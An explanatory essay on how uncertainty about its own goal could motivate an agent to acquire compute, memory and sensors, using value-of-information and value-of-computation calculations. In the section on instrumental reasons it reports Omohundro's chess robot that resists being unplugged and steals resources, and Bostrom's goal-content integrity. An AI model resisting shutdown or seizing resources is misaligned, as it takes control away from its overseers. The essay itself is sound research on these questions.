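# Learning one's own goals as a reason for an agent to enlarge itself

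## What it means for an agent to be unsure of its own goal

An agent is anything that picks among acts, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choice, and most of the theory treats the agent's goal as settled. But an agent can also be unsure which goal is its own, and then it may do better to find out before it acts. Finding out can take computing power, memory and sensors, so doubt about its goal may give an agent a reason to acquire these for its own use, which is called self-enlargement. Not every unsure agent has this reason, and its strength varies a great deal among those that do.

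### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent has more reason to bring about. The wiki entry *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. This agent prefers a sure vanilla to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, because the gamble's average utility is half of 8, or 4. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the average becomes 5.6 and the agent prefers the gamble.

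The figures 4 and 5.6 are expected utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act $a$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $a$. Decision theorists often read these probabilities as credences: degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

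Utilities carry more information than a ranking does, because the sizes of the gaps between them can affect which act is best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker with credence 0.6 in rain decides whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which act is best. But an agent weighing several utility functions can't freely rescale each one separately, because a unit of one must count for as much as a unit of another.

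### Spreading credence over goals

An agent under goal uncertainty does the same arithmetic one level up. It has several candidate goals, each of them a utility function that may be its true one. It spreads credence over them and intends to serve whichever is true. To value an act, it works out the act's expected utility under each candidate and then averages the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(a)$$

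Here $p_i$ is the agent's credence that candidate $i$ is its true goal, and $EU_i(a)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ if candidate $i$ is the true goal.

In the simplest case, an ordinary fact determines which candidate goal is the true one. Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI, gives a deliberately silly example in *Moral uncertainty*. An agent assigns eating cake a utility of 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent has one precise overarching rule, which Arbital calls a meta-utility function, but the utility this rule assigns to cake depends on who shot whom. Historical records, such as the archives in Dallas, are therefore evidence about what the agent should want. If it has credence 0.9 that Oswald was the killer, the expected utility of eating cake is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2.

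Arbital concludes that the agent will be motivated to look into political history. This follows only if the agent also has an alternative to cake with a utility between 8 and 10. If the only other option is going hungry, with a utility of 0, the agent eats the cake whatever the history turns out to be, and the research gains it nothing. If it can also choose a slice of pie worth 9, the research is useful because the agent currently picks the pie but would switch to cake if it unexpectedly learned that cake was worth 10.

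The agent also has to be able to find out the fact. Arbital gives the example of a fair quantum coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys with explosives. Heads makes $U_1$ the true utility function and tails makes it $U_2$. If the agent thinks it can never learn how the coin fell, it is still unsure in a sense, but it will behave exactly like an agent that is certain of the single utility function $0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$.

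The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* warns that, in general, spreading credence over several possible goals does not by itself make an agent act cautiously until it knows more, though many people find it intuitive that it would. The agent's caution depends on how far it expects its credence to move. One commenter suspected that even an agent that expects its credence to move would need some deeper utility function that values self-discovery, and another explained why it would not. Suppose that someone draws one utility function from the agent's pool, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and scores the agent by it. A plan that maximises the expected score will include looking for clues about which function was drawn, whenever the clues are useful enough to justify the effort, so the agent will want to learn in order to score well.

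### Is this just uncertainty about the world?

For most purposes, an agent's uncertainty about its own goal is a special case of ordinary uncertainty, as the cake agent illustrates. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) defends this view against the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul argued that someone who has never eaten Vegemite cannot straightforwardly use decision theory to decide whether to try it, because they have no access to the utility they would assign to the taste.

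The post answers with the example of a room in which a visitor will either gain £5 or lose £5. One can describe the visitor as not knowing their own utility for entering, or equally well as knowing how much they value £5 but not what the room holds. On the second description the problem is routine, and entering is worth 0 if the visitor considers both outcomes equally likely and utility is proportional to money. Vegemite is harder, because a newcomer cannot list the possible tastes. The post therefore leaves out the tastes and assigns credences directly to statements of the form "my utility for this is 10". The expected utility is still the sum of each possible utility multiplied by its credence. Choosing those credences is awkward when there is little evidence, but the same difficulty arises for any question with little evidence.

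London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, deny that the translation covers every case. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. At first each sees only two options, splitting it or fighting for the whole. On reflection, the arborist realises that the seeds are what matters, and the baker realises that it is the rind, for its zest. Giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker therefore suits both better than the plain split they had in mind. Neither had a credence in that division beforehand, because neither had distinguished it from other ways of splitting the fruit.

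I think of these as two models with different reach.

The narrower model, which spreads credence over a fixed list of candidate goals, is older and easier to calculate with. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot set it out in the 1970s as "adaptive utility", but it then received little attention, according to Houlding (2008) in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. The calculations that follow use this model. It suits an agent that can already name the goals it is choosing between, and it leaves out discoveries like the one about the orange.

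### A fixed goal and a changing one

Someone who tries Vegemite and hates it has learned something about tastes they already had. Becoming a parent can instead change what a person values. A person who now values time with friends above time with a hypothetical child may reverse that ranking after the birth. That person might know both utility functions perfectly in advance, in which case the birth replaces one goal with another without resolving any uncertainty.

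In the model, learning changes the agent's credences $p_i$ in the candidate goals, but not the candidates themselves or the agent's aim of serving whichever is true. A goal change replaces that aim. The two can look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent pursues one thing this year and another the next. But an agent that is unsure of its goal has reason to welcome its later judgment as a correction, while an agent that foresees a goal change usually has reason to prevent it, because a future self with other goals will do less for the present ones.

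In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this second tendency goal-content integrity. He also remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are and want to revise their beliefs about them as they learn more about themselves. A useful test of whether an agent is unsure of its goal, then, is whether it would defer today to what it expects to conclude after more evidence. The test is harder to apply when the agent's actions can influence that conclusion, a problem Armstrong (2015) analyses in *Motivated Value Selection*.

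### Instrumental reasons, and where the question comes from

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it would help bring about something else the agent wants. For example, few people want a train ticket for its own sake; they want it so they can travel. Some means help with so many ends that an observer can predict an agent will seek them even without knowing the agent's goal. This idea has been prominent in the debate about advanced AI.

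Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he gives the example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged and steals resources, because it can't play chess as well if it is switched off or short of resources.

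Omohundro's list also includes a drive to clarify goals, which is a little different from being unsure of them. He worries that designers may leave a system's goal implicit in its code. Before such a system rewrites itself, it needs to state the goal explicitly so that its later versions still serve it. The chess robot has to write down its one goal properly, but it need not doubt that the goal is to play chess.

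Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a felt urge. He noted that many people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two of the means he lists, cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition, bear directly on self-enlargement. Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer less knowledge if it takes a lot of time or effort to acquire. Bostrom's argument concerns an observer who does not know the agent's goal,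 whereas under goal uncertainty the agent itself does not know it.

A year earlier, Dewey (2011) had described an agent of that kind, the value learner, in *Learning What to Value*. He proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. He argued that the goals of reinforcement learning agents would often conflict with people's, since maximising reward is not a human goal. A value learner's designers give it a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, along with a rule for what counts as evidence about which is right.

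The post *Value learners & wireheading* describes how such an agent chooses. It considers every possible future history $h$ of its own actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_i P(U_i \mid h)\,U_i(h)$$

The inner sum weights each utility function by the credence the agent would have in it after living through that history, not by its credence today. The agent's current choice therefore takes into account what it would learn along the way.

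*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, compares a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying to find out more. It also contrasts a value learner with a reinforcement learner, using the example of an owner who says "friendly" when the AI does well. The reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, while the value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else it cares about. Tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable. Commenters on the post doubted that the distinction would be so clear in a real system.

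### The running example

The calculations from here on use one small example. An agent has a stock of 100 units of resources to spend on its goal. It has credence 0.6 that goal 1 is its true goal and 0.4 that goal 2 is. It can spend the stock on any of three acts. Act A advances goal 1 and does nothing for goal 2, and act B does the reverse. Act C is a hedge, an act that does fairly well under every candidate goal.

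| Act | Utility if goal 1 is true (credence 0.6) | Utility if goal 2 is true (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| C (hedge) | 55 | 55 | 55 |

If the agent must act now, it does A, which has an expected utility of 60. It accepts a 40% chance of achieving nothing, although it could have had a guaranteed 55. This illustrates the forum post's warning, because being unsure of its goal has not made the agent cautious. The hedge is the best act only when the agent's credence in goal 1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. Dividing the stock between A and B doesn't help either, assuming that each act's yield is proportional to how much of the stock the agent uses on it. An even division yields 50 whichever goal is true, which is less than the hedge yields, and no division has an expected utility above 60.

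The table also depends on a common unit for the two goals. Doubling every number in the goal 2 column makes B the best act at 80, with C at 77 and A still at 60. Adding a constant to the column would not change the ranking, because it raises all three acts equally. The exchange rate between the goals has to come from something other than evidence about which goal is true. The example assumes a rate of one to one.

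The first step in judging whether such an agent has a motive to enlarge itself is to find the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from knowing the true goal before acting. No learning can be worth more than this. The next step is to identify what the agent does not know, whether compute, memory or sensors would let it find out, and whether it would want an honest answer. The gain from learning must then be compared with what the agent gives up to learn, to see whether it should learn first or act now. The same agent may have other reasons to grow, which need to be separated from this one. The remaining questions are how the motive changes as the stakes rise, whether it ever runs out, and how this analysis applies to an AI whose designers deliberately made it unsure of its goal.

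## Calculate the most that knowing the goal could be worth

The value of perfect information is the expected utility the agent would have if it learned its true goal before acting, minus the expected utility of the best act it can choose now. In the running example, an agent that knew its goal would do A if goal 1 were true and B if goal 2 were true, and would get 100 either way. Without that knowledge, its best act is A, with an expected utility of 60. The value of perfect information is therefore 100 − 60 = 40.

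We can check this figure by looking at how the news would change what the agent does, since all of the value has to come from cases in which the agent changes its act. With probability 0.6, it learns that goal 1 is true, does A as it would have done anyway, and gains nothing. With probability 0.4, it learns that goal 2 is true, switches from A to B, and gets 100 instead of 0. The average gain is again 0.4 × 100 = 40.

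In symbols, with $p_i$ and $EU_i(a)$ as before,

$$VPI = \sum_i p_i \max_a EU_i(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(a)$$

Knowing the goal adds 100 − 60 = 40. The baseline is 60 because an agent that had to act now would do A, not the hedge. Subtracting the hedge's guaranteed 55 instead would give 45, which is too high.

### Good's theorem

If learning is free, it never lowers the expected utility of a decision and often raises it. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. For example, someone betting on a horse could use the probability that it wins given only who the jockey is, or the probability given many other facts as well, and each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions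 to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on decision theory.

Good had facts about the world in mind, but the proof uses only credences and utilities, so it carries over to candidate goals. Let $a^*$ be the agent's best act now. Whichever candidate $i$ is true, the best act for that candidate does at least as well under it as $a^*$ does:

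$$\max_a EU_i(a) \;\ge\; EU_i(a^*)$$

Multiply both sides by $p_i$ and add up over the candidates:

$$\sum_i p_i \max_a EU_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(a^*) \;=\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(a)$$

The left side is the expected maximum and the right side is the maximum expectation. Their difference is the value of perfect information, which is therefore at least zero. It equals zero only if $a^*$ is a best act under every candidate goal to which the agent gives any credence.

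Good's own version covers any free observation, including one that leaves some doubt. The same inequality shows why no such observation can be worth more than perfect information. After an imperfect observation, the agent still has to pick one act for all the remaining candidate goals, whereas an agent that knew its goal could pick the best act for that goal. So in the running example, 40 is the most that any amount of compute, memory or sensors could add by telling the agent its goal.

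Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem rests on assumptions that can fail. London and Mohseni mention that the agent must lose nothing by getting the information and that its acts must not affect the facts it is asking about.

### A series of choices

Most agents make many choices, not one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the same quantity for an agent that moves step by step through a set of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and does the job of a utility function. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect, with later rewards discounted. The agent has a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, whose average is $\bar R$. Turner's "value of reward information", starting from state $s$, is

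$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_\pi V_R^\pi(s)\Big] \;-\; \max_\pi V_{\bar R}^\pi(s)$$

where $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under $R$. The first term is what the agent would collect on average if it knew the true reward function from the start and followed the best policy for it. The second is what it would collect by following one policy throughout, chosen to suit the average reward function. The average is the right thing to use because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected value over all the candidates is the same as its value under their average. (The agent that can never learn how the sealed quantum coin fell was in this position.) Turner's proof that the quantity is never negative takes four lines and works the same way as Good's.

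Turner's second term, the baseline, describes an agent that learns nothing along the way. An agent that will pick up clues without special effort can do better than this baseline, so being told the answer in advance is worth less to it. In the extreme case, if a message will reveal the true goal anyway before the agent has to commit its stock, further effort to find out is worth nothing, although Turner's formula still gives 40.

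Turner lists as an open question when the value of reward information is small.

### When the value is small

A large part of the answer comes from rearranging the formula. The regret of an act under a candidate goal is how far it falls short of the best act for that goal. The value of perfect information is the lowest expected regret the agent can achieve with a single act:

$$VPI = \min_a \sum_i p_i \Big[\max_b EU_i(b) - EU_i(a)\Big]$$

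In the running example, A has an expected regret of 0.4 × 100 = 40, B has 0.6 × 100 = 60, and the hedge has 45 whichever goal is true. The lowest of these, 40, is the most that knowing the goal could be worth, as before. So this value is small when some act comes close to the best under every candidate goal, or falls well short only under candidates that the agent thinks very unlikely.

If one act is best under every candidate goal, knowing the goal adds no value to that choice, however unsure the agent is. This often happens with first moves. Suppose the agent's 100 units are in a warehouse that will flood tonight. Moving them is the best first step under both goals, so the agent does no better by learning its goal before the move than after it. Knowing the goal could still be worth the full 40 when the agent chooses between A and B, but it can wait until then to learn it. If Bostrom is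 right that many goals call for the same means, the same early moves will be best under many candidate goals, and acquiring resources may be one of them. An agent in that position might well enlarge itself, but for reasons other than learning its goal.

A good hedge also lowers the ceiling. It has to yield more than the 60 that A already offers, so the hedge in the running example, C, has no effect at 55. If C yielded 90 under both goals, the agent's best act now would be worth 90, the agent would still get 100 with perfect knowledge, and the value of perfect information would fall from 40 to 10. If C yielded 100, that value would fall to zero. (Torsell says that free evidence strictly helps unless the set of best acts is the same for every possible result. This last case shows that the condition is a little too strong. The best acts are A and C under goal 1 and B and C under goal 2, so the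 sets differ, but learning gains nothing because C is in both.) Anyone assessing a real agent should therefore look hard for hedges first. In this example, overlooking one that yields 90 would make the motive to learn look four times as strong as it is.

The value also depends on the agent's credences. If its credence in goal 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the value drops from 40 to 5. But a small credence in another goal doesn't guarantee a small value, because the regret it multiplies may be very large.

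*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example of this. An ice-cream seller can reserve a beach stall for $10 and will sell $50 worth if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. Sun and rain are equally likely, so reserving has an expected profit of $15. A perfect forecast would save the seller the $10 fee when it rains, which is half the time, so it is worth $5. The book then applies the same calculation to moral views.

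The paper's main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would provide one extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. A campaign against caged hens would move 3,800 hens out of cages for every $100. She is 99% sure that this has no value, and has 1% credence that each hen moved is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The hen campaign then has an expected value of 38,000 years, so she would fund the malaria charity. But if hens do matter, the campaign is worth 3.8 million years, and she would gain 3.7 million by switching. She gives that a 1% chance, so perfect information is worth 37,000 years to her, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. With a fixed budget of $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out, since the remaining 73%, spent with that knowledge, would do as much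 good in expectation as the whole sum does now. The credences are invented, but they were chosen as figures that could, in simplified form, have represented the views of a real foundation's leadership at one time.

So far the list of candidate goals and acts has been fixed. In London and Mohseni's wider model, an agent can also discover distinctions it hadn't thought of. This gives the stronger result that reflection has strictly positive value, before subtracting any utility the agent loses by reflecting. The agent splits its current best act into finer versions. The utility it assigns the act now is the average of what it expects to assign after reflection, but once it can tell the versions apart, it can choose the better one. If an act worth 60 turns out to have one version worth 50 and another worth 70, the agent can now choose the one worth 70.

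The word "strictly" depends on London and Mohseni's assumptions that the agent gives some probability to every region of possible results, including improvements, and that exact ties have probability zero. These assumptions exclude an agent that is sure reflection would change nothing. The theorem also puts no lower limit on the gain, so the gain could be too small to matter.

### The sum needs a common scale

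The calculation adds utilities from different candidate goals, so it depends on the exchange rate between them, which the running example sets at one to one. This step most often goes wrong in the choice of that rate. Multiplying every goal 2 payoff in the example by ten changes neither the evidence nor how the acts compare under either goal alone, but it makes B the best act, at 400. Act A is still worth 60, and the hedge is worth 253. Perfect knowledge yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 460, so the value of perfect information is 60.

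The table shows the effect of several multipliers, with all utilities in goal 1's units. The last column gives the largest share of the stock that the agent would give up to learn its goal, assuming each act's yield is proportional to the resources left for it.

| Goal 2 payoffs multiplied by | Best act now | Its expected utility | With perfect knowledge | Value of perfect information | Share of stock |
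|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 60 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| 1 | A | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 1.5 | C (hedge) | 66 | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| 10 | B | 400 | 460 | 60 | 13% |

The value of knowing the goal can rise in absolute terms but fall as a share of the agent's stock. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 increases the value from 40 to 60, but the agent now expects so much from B that it would give up only 13% of its stock to be sure of its goal. Measured as a share of the stock, the motive to learn is strongest when the two goals have roughly equal weight. If one counts for much more than the other, the agent serves that one and has little reason to learn which goal it has.

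Another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples depends on the same choice, although they don't draw attention to it. Sophie is choosing between a career that saves 100 lives abroad and one that improves the lives of 22 relatives, each by 0.3 of the value of a life saved. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and has 5% credence that they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that helping her family has the same value on both views. On that scale, the family career has an expected value of 660 and the career abroad 595, and perfect information is worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467. To get it, she should be willing to spend 41.4% of a 40-year working life, or a little over 16 years, studying ethics.

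If the example instead holds the value of helping strangers constant, the family career is worth about 627 and the other 100. If Sophie learns that everyone matters equally, she gains only 100 − 6.6 = 93.4 by switching, so perfect information is worth 4.67, which would justify less than four months of study. Her credences and what each view implies about the two careers are the same in both versions, so the difference between sixteen years and four months is entirely due to which quantity the example holds fixed.

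### Range and variance normalisation

Where nothing fixes the exchange rate, one option is to rescale every candidate in the same standard way. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the best available option under each moral theory as equally good, and the worst as equally bad. This would undo the multiplication by ten by shrinking goal 2's range from 0–1,000 back to 0–100, and the value of perfect information would return to 40. Turner uses a similar method for regret. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies a policy's regret by ten, so Turner divides regret by the gap between the best and worst attainable values.

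Range normalisation can inflate the value of information. Suppose the choice of act really matters very little if goal 2 is true, with B worth 1, A worth 0 and the hedge worth 0.55. Knowing the goal is then worth 0.4. Stretching goal 2's range to 0–100 raises this to 40, which gives the agent a strong motive to learn its goal even though little is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if the stakes are low according to a theory, we should represent them as low. Fixing the range over all the decisions an agent could ever face, and not just over the acts in front of it, reduces the distortion.

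Critics have also called the rule arbitrary. Andrew Sepielli asked why one should equalise theories' maximums and minimums rather than, say, their maximums and means. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about a rule for comparing people's utilities. Lockhart defended the rule as a kind of fair competition between theories, like giving each voter one vote. MacAskill and colleagues reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They think "equal say" has some appeal when two theories can't be compared, but they argue that equalising ranges doesn't give theories an equal say.

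Their example is someone with 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% credence in a utilitarian view. The worst possible outcome on the utilitarian view is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. On the absolutist view, nearly every act is either permissible or forbidden, so a lie is at the bottom of the scale. Equalising the ranges makes that lie as bad as forcing the 10 billion people to live in agony. This person then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save their own family, even if their credence in the absolutist view were 0.000001%.

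The paper's alternative, variance normalisation, divides each theory's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, so that every theory ends up with the same spread. Two of the paper's arguments lead to equal variances. The first is geometrical. A theory that gives every option the same number has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. The second is that, starting from complete ignorance about how credence is divided, a slight increase in the credence of any theory should do the same amount of good, as that theory measures good.

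The two methods agree on the running example because its columns contain the same three numbers in a different order. They give different answers if eight new acts replace the hedge, each worth 50 under goal 1, with four worth 100 under goal 2 and four worth nothing. Both columns still run from 0 to 100, so range normalisation doesn't change them. The best acts are then the four worth 50 under goal 1 and 100 under goal 2. Each has an expected utility of 70, so the agent would give up as much as 30% of its stock for perfect knowledge. But most of goal 1's utilities are now 50, with a standard deviation of about 22, while goal 2's are all 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50. Variance normalisation therefore makes a unit of goal 1 count about 2.2 times as much as a unit of goal 2. This makes A the best act, and the most the agent would give up falls to 23% of its stock.

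Variance also depends on how we count options. MacAskill and colleagues show that two theories with equal variances over four options can have unequal variances if we describe one of those options as two. They therefore give each option a size, so that splitting one in half leaves the variance unchanged. This solves the technical problem, but somebody still has to choose the sizes, and I don't see why that choice is less arbitrary than choosing a scale.

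### Is any scale the right one?

MacAskill and colleagues credit Ittay Nissan-Rozen with a general argument that no scale is privileged. Multiplying all of a goal's utilities by ten doesn't change how the goal ranks gambles. So if that ranking is all there is to a goal, the size of its unit is a convention, and it is meaningless to say that a unit of goal 1 is larger or smaller than a unit of goal 2.

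Natural-looking scales can also give strange results. Brian Hedden considered someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness and counts one unit of each as equal. This person would have to support quadrupling a population of 6 billion at the cost of halving average happiness, unless they were more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters. Hedden argued that no choice of unit fixes this for all cases, because one view or the other dominates as the population change gets larger or smaller.

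MacAskill and colleagues think the general argument proves too much, because some comparisons are obvious. For example, two versions of utilitarianism might differ only over whether animals count. Both versions agree about everything that affects only humans, so saving a human life is surely worth the same on both, and that sets a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues accept that other pairs of views may share no value that could set one. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. But using that agreement to set the scale gives very different answers depending on whether the people have lived for 16 years or 64.

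I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, and it suggests checking whether anything puts an agent's candidate utility functions on a common scale. Arbital's cake-eating agent has no problem of scale, because a single rule sets the utility of cake in every case. The same holds for an agent whose designers wrote its utility functions as variations on one theme or stated the exchange rate between them. The problem arises when the candidates come from separate sources and nothing connects them.

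Even then, the choice of scale affects how strong the motive is, but not whether it exists. The value of perfect information is zero exactly when some act is best under every candidate, and rescaling a candidate never changes which acts are best under it. London and Mohseni use the same fact when they show that reflection sometimes uncovers an act that is best by every one of an agent's values, which lets the agent choose without deciding how to weigh them. Without such an act, it is sensible to calculate the value for each exchange rate that seems defensible and report the range. In the running example, multipliers between 0.1 and 10 give values from 4 to 60, and the value is 40 only at one to one.

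## Identify what the agent does not know and which resource could tell it

A value of perfect information of 40 gives an agent a reason to acquire a resource only if the resource could help reveal the agent's goal. Suppose the agent in the running example is the executor of an uncle's estate, who has 100 units and wants to spend them as the uncle wished. Goal 1 is to fund the village library and goal 2 is to fund the chapel. Act A is a grant to the library, act B is a grant to the chapel, and the hedge is a general fund for the village. The executor has credence 0.6 that the uncle wanted to fund the library.

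The executor might be unsure because the uncle signed two wills, one for each building, and only the later one counts. The executor is then missing a fact about the world, namely which will came later. A notary entered both dates in a register, so the resource that helps is sensors, which would let the executor see the register.

Or the uncle might have left a single will that gives the money to the library if he spent more on books than on candles over forty years, and to the chapel otherwise. The executor knows this formula and has every receipt, but it hasn't added them up, so it needs compute.

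The uncle might instead have left the money to whichever building has a hammerbeam roof. The executor has seen both roofs but doesn't know what a hammerbeam is. It has to learn the concept first, which takes a richer model of buildings and enough memory to hold it.

Finally, the uncle might have left the money to the building he loved more, although he had never compared them and had no settled preference. Then no resource could help, because there is nothing to find out. The formula for the value of perfect information still gives 40, because it uses only the executor's credences and the payoffs.

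An agent may also need several resources at once. If the notary wrote the register in cipher, the executor needs both a sensor to see the page and compute to decipher it. Either one alone is worth nothing, and together they are worth up to 40, so crediting each with 40 would count the same gain twice. The executor could also telephone the notary, which would settle the matter without the executor enlarging itself.

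### Putting a price on thinking

An agent with unlimited computing power would never be stuck on the receipts. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes a classification by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a perfectly rational agent takes the best action in every state, however much calculation that requires. Real agents have to decide how long to think. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who must react quickly to a sudden obstacle with someone choosing retirement investments, who does better to reason slowly.

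Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a measure for this decision in 1991, the value of computation. For a single computation $c$ it is

$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $b$ stands for the agent's beliefs now and $b'$ for its beliefs after the computation. The first term is the expected utility of the act the agent would choose after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of the act it would choose now.

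This is the value of an observation minus the resources it uses, applied to a computation instead. Adding up receipts gives the executor no new information from outside, but it changes the executor's beliefs, and the executor chooses an act based only on beliefs and utilities. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out, computations and external actions may compete for an agent's time and energy, so it makes sense to measure what they use in the same unit.

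Suppose a quick count of some of the receipts identifies the right building with probability 0.8, whichever building that is. The executor would follow the result either way, so the expected utility is 80, against 60 without the count. If the count uses up 5 units of stock, the expected utility falls to 80% of 95, or 76, and the value of the computation is 76 − 60 = 16. A glimpse of the notary's register that was equally reliable and used as much stock would be worth the same.

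Looking one computation ahead can make thinking seem worthless when it isn't. Suppose a smaller count points to the right building with probability only 0.55. If it points to the chapel, the executor's credence in the library falls from 0.6 to about 0.551, and the library grant is still just ahead of the hedge. One small count can't change the decision, so on its own it is worth nothing. But if two such counts with independent errors both point to the chapel, the credence falls to about 0.501 and the executor switches to the hedge. Before costs, the pair is worth about 1.2. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the problem by defining the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The agent stops thinking when no computation has positive value. (Finding the best sequence is a computation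 too, so a real agent has to fall back on rules of thumb at some point.)

The comparison with evidence is imperfect because the receipts already imply the answer, so an agent whose credences fully obeyed the laws of probability would be certain of it. The executor's 0.6 is a forecast of how its own arithmetic will come out. Good's theorem applies to thinking only if the agent's current forecast equals the average of what it expects to believe afterwards. An agent with badly calibrated forecasts can run computations it should have skipped.

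Some proposals for AI would deliberately give a system a goal of this sort. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of an action as how good the designer would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise definition of this kind, based on a calculation far too long for anyone to run. An agent with this goal could use computing power to predict roughly where the reflection would end without finishing the calculation, much as the executor can sample the receipts, and act on its best estimate in the meantime.

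Other exact formulas allow no such shortcut. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose goal is to make a certain hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can estimate the output without calculating it in full, and no agent inside the universe could do that for the universe's whole state. This agent knows exactly what it wants but has no idea which acts serve that goal, and no feasible amount of computing would help it find out. The executor would have a similar problem if the choice between library and chapel depended on such a calculation.

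### Reflection that splits one act into two

The receipts do not change the executor's list of acts, but the kind of reflection that London and Mohseni model does. In their model, the agent replaces an act $A$ with more specific versions of it, two in the simplest case. For example, the executor might realise that a grant to the library could pay for shelves or for a new roof.

After reflection the agent will assign utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the finer acts, and credences $p_1$ and $p_2$ to its doing each of them. (In the decision theory they use, agents have credences about their own acts.) Beforehand it has only a probability distribution over these four numbers. London and Mohseni require that distribution to obey what they call the refinement reflection principle:

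$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2}{p_1 + p_2}\right]$$

The utility an agent assigns today to an act it has not yet split must equal what it expects the weighted average of the act's parts' utilities to be. If the agent expected reflection to raise this average, it should already have valued the act more highly.

Their theorem that reflection has strictly positive value assumes this principle, and also that the agent is uncertain enough about what reflection will reveal. Let $V_0$ be the utility of its best act now, which it splits in two, and $V_1$ the utility of its best act afterwards. Writing $q$ for $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, the proof is one line:

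$$\mathbb{E}[V_1] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u_1,u_2\}\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big] \;=\; V_0$$

The first step holds because the agent can pick the better part after reflection, or some other act if that is even better. The second holds because the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average that gives weight to both. The last step is the reflection principle.

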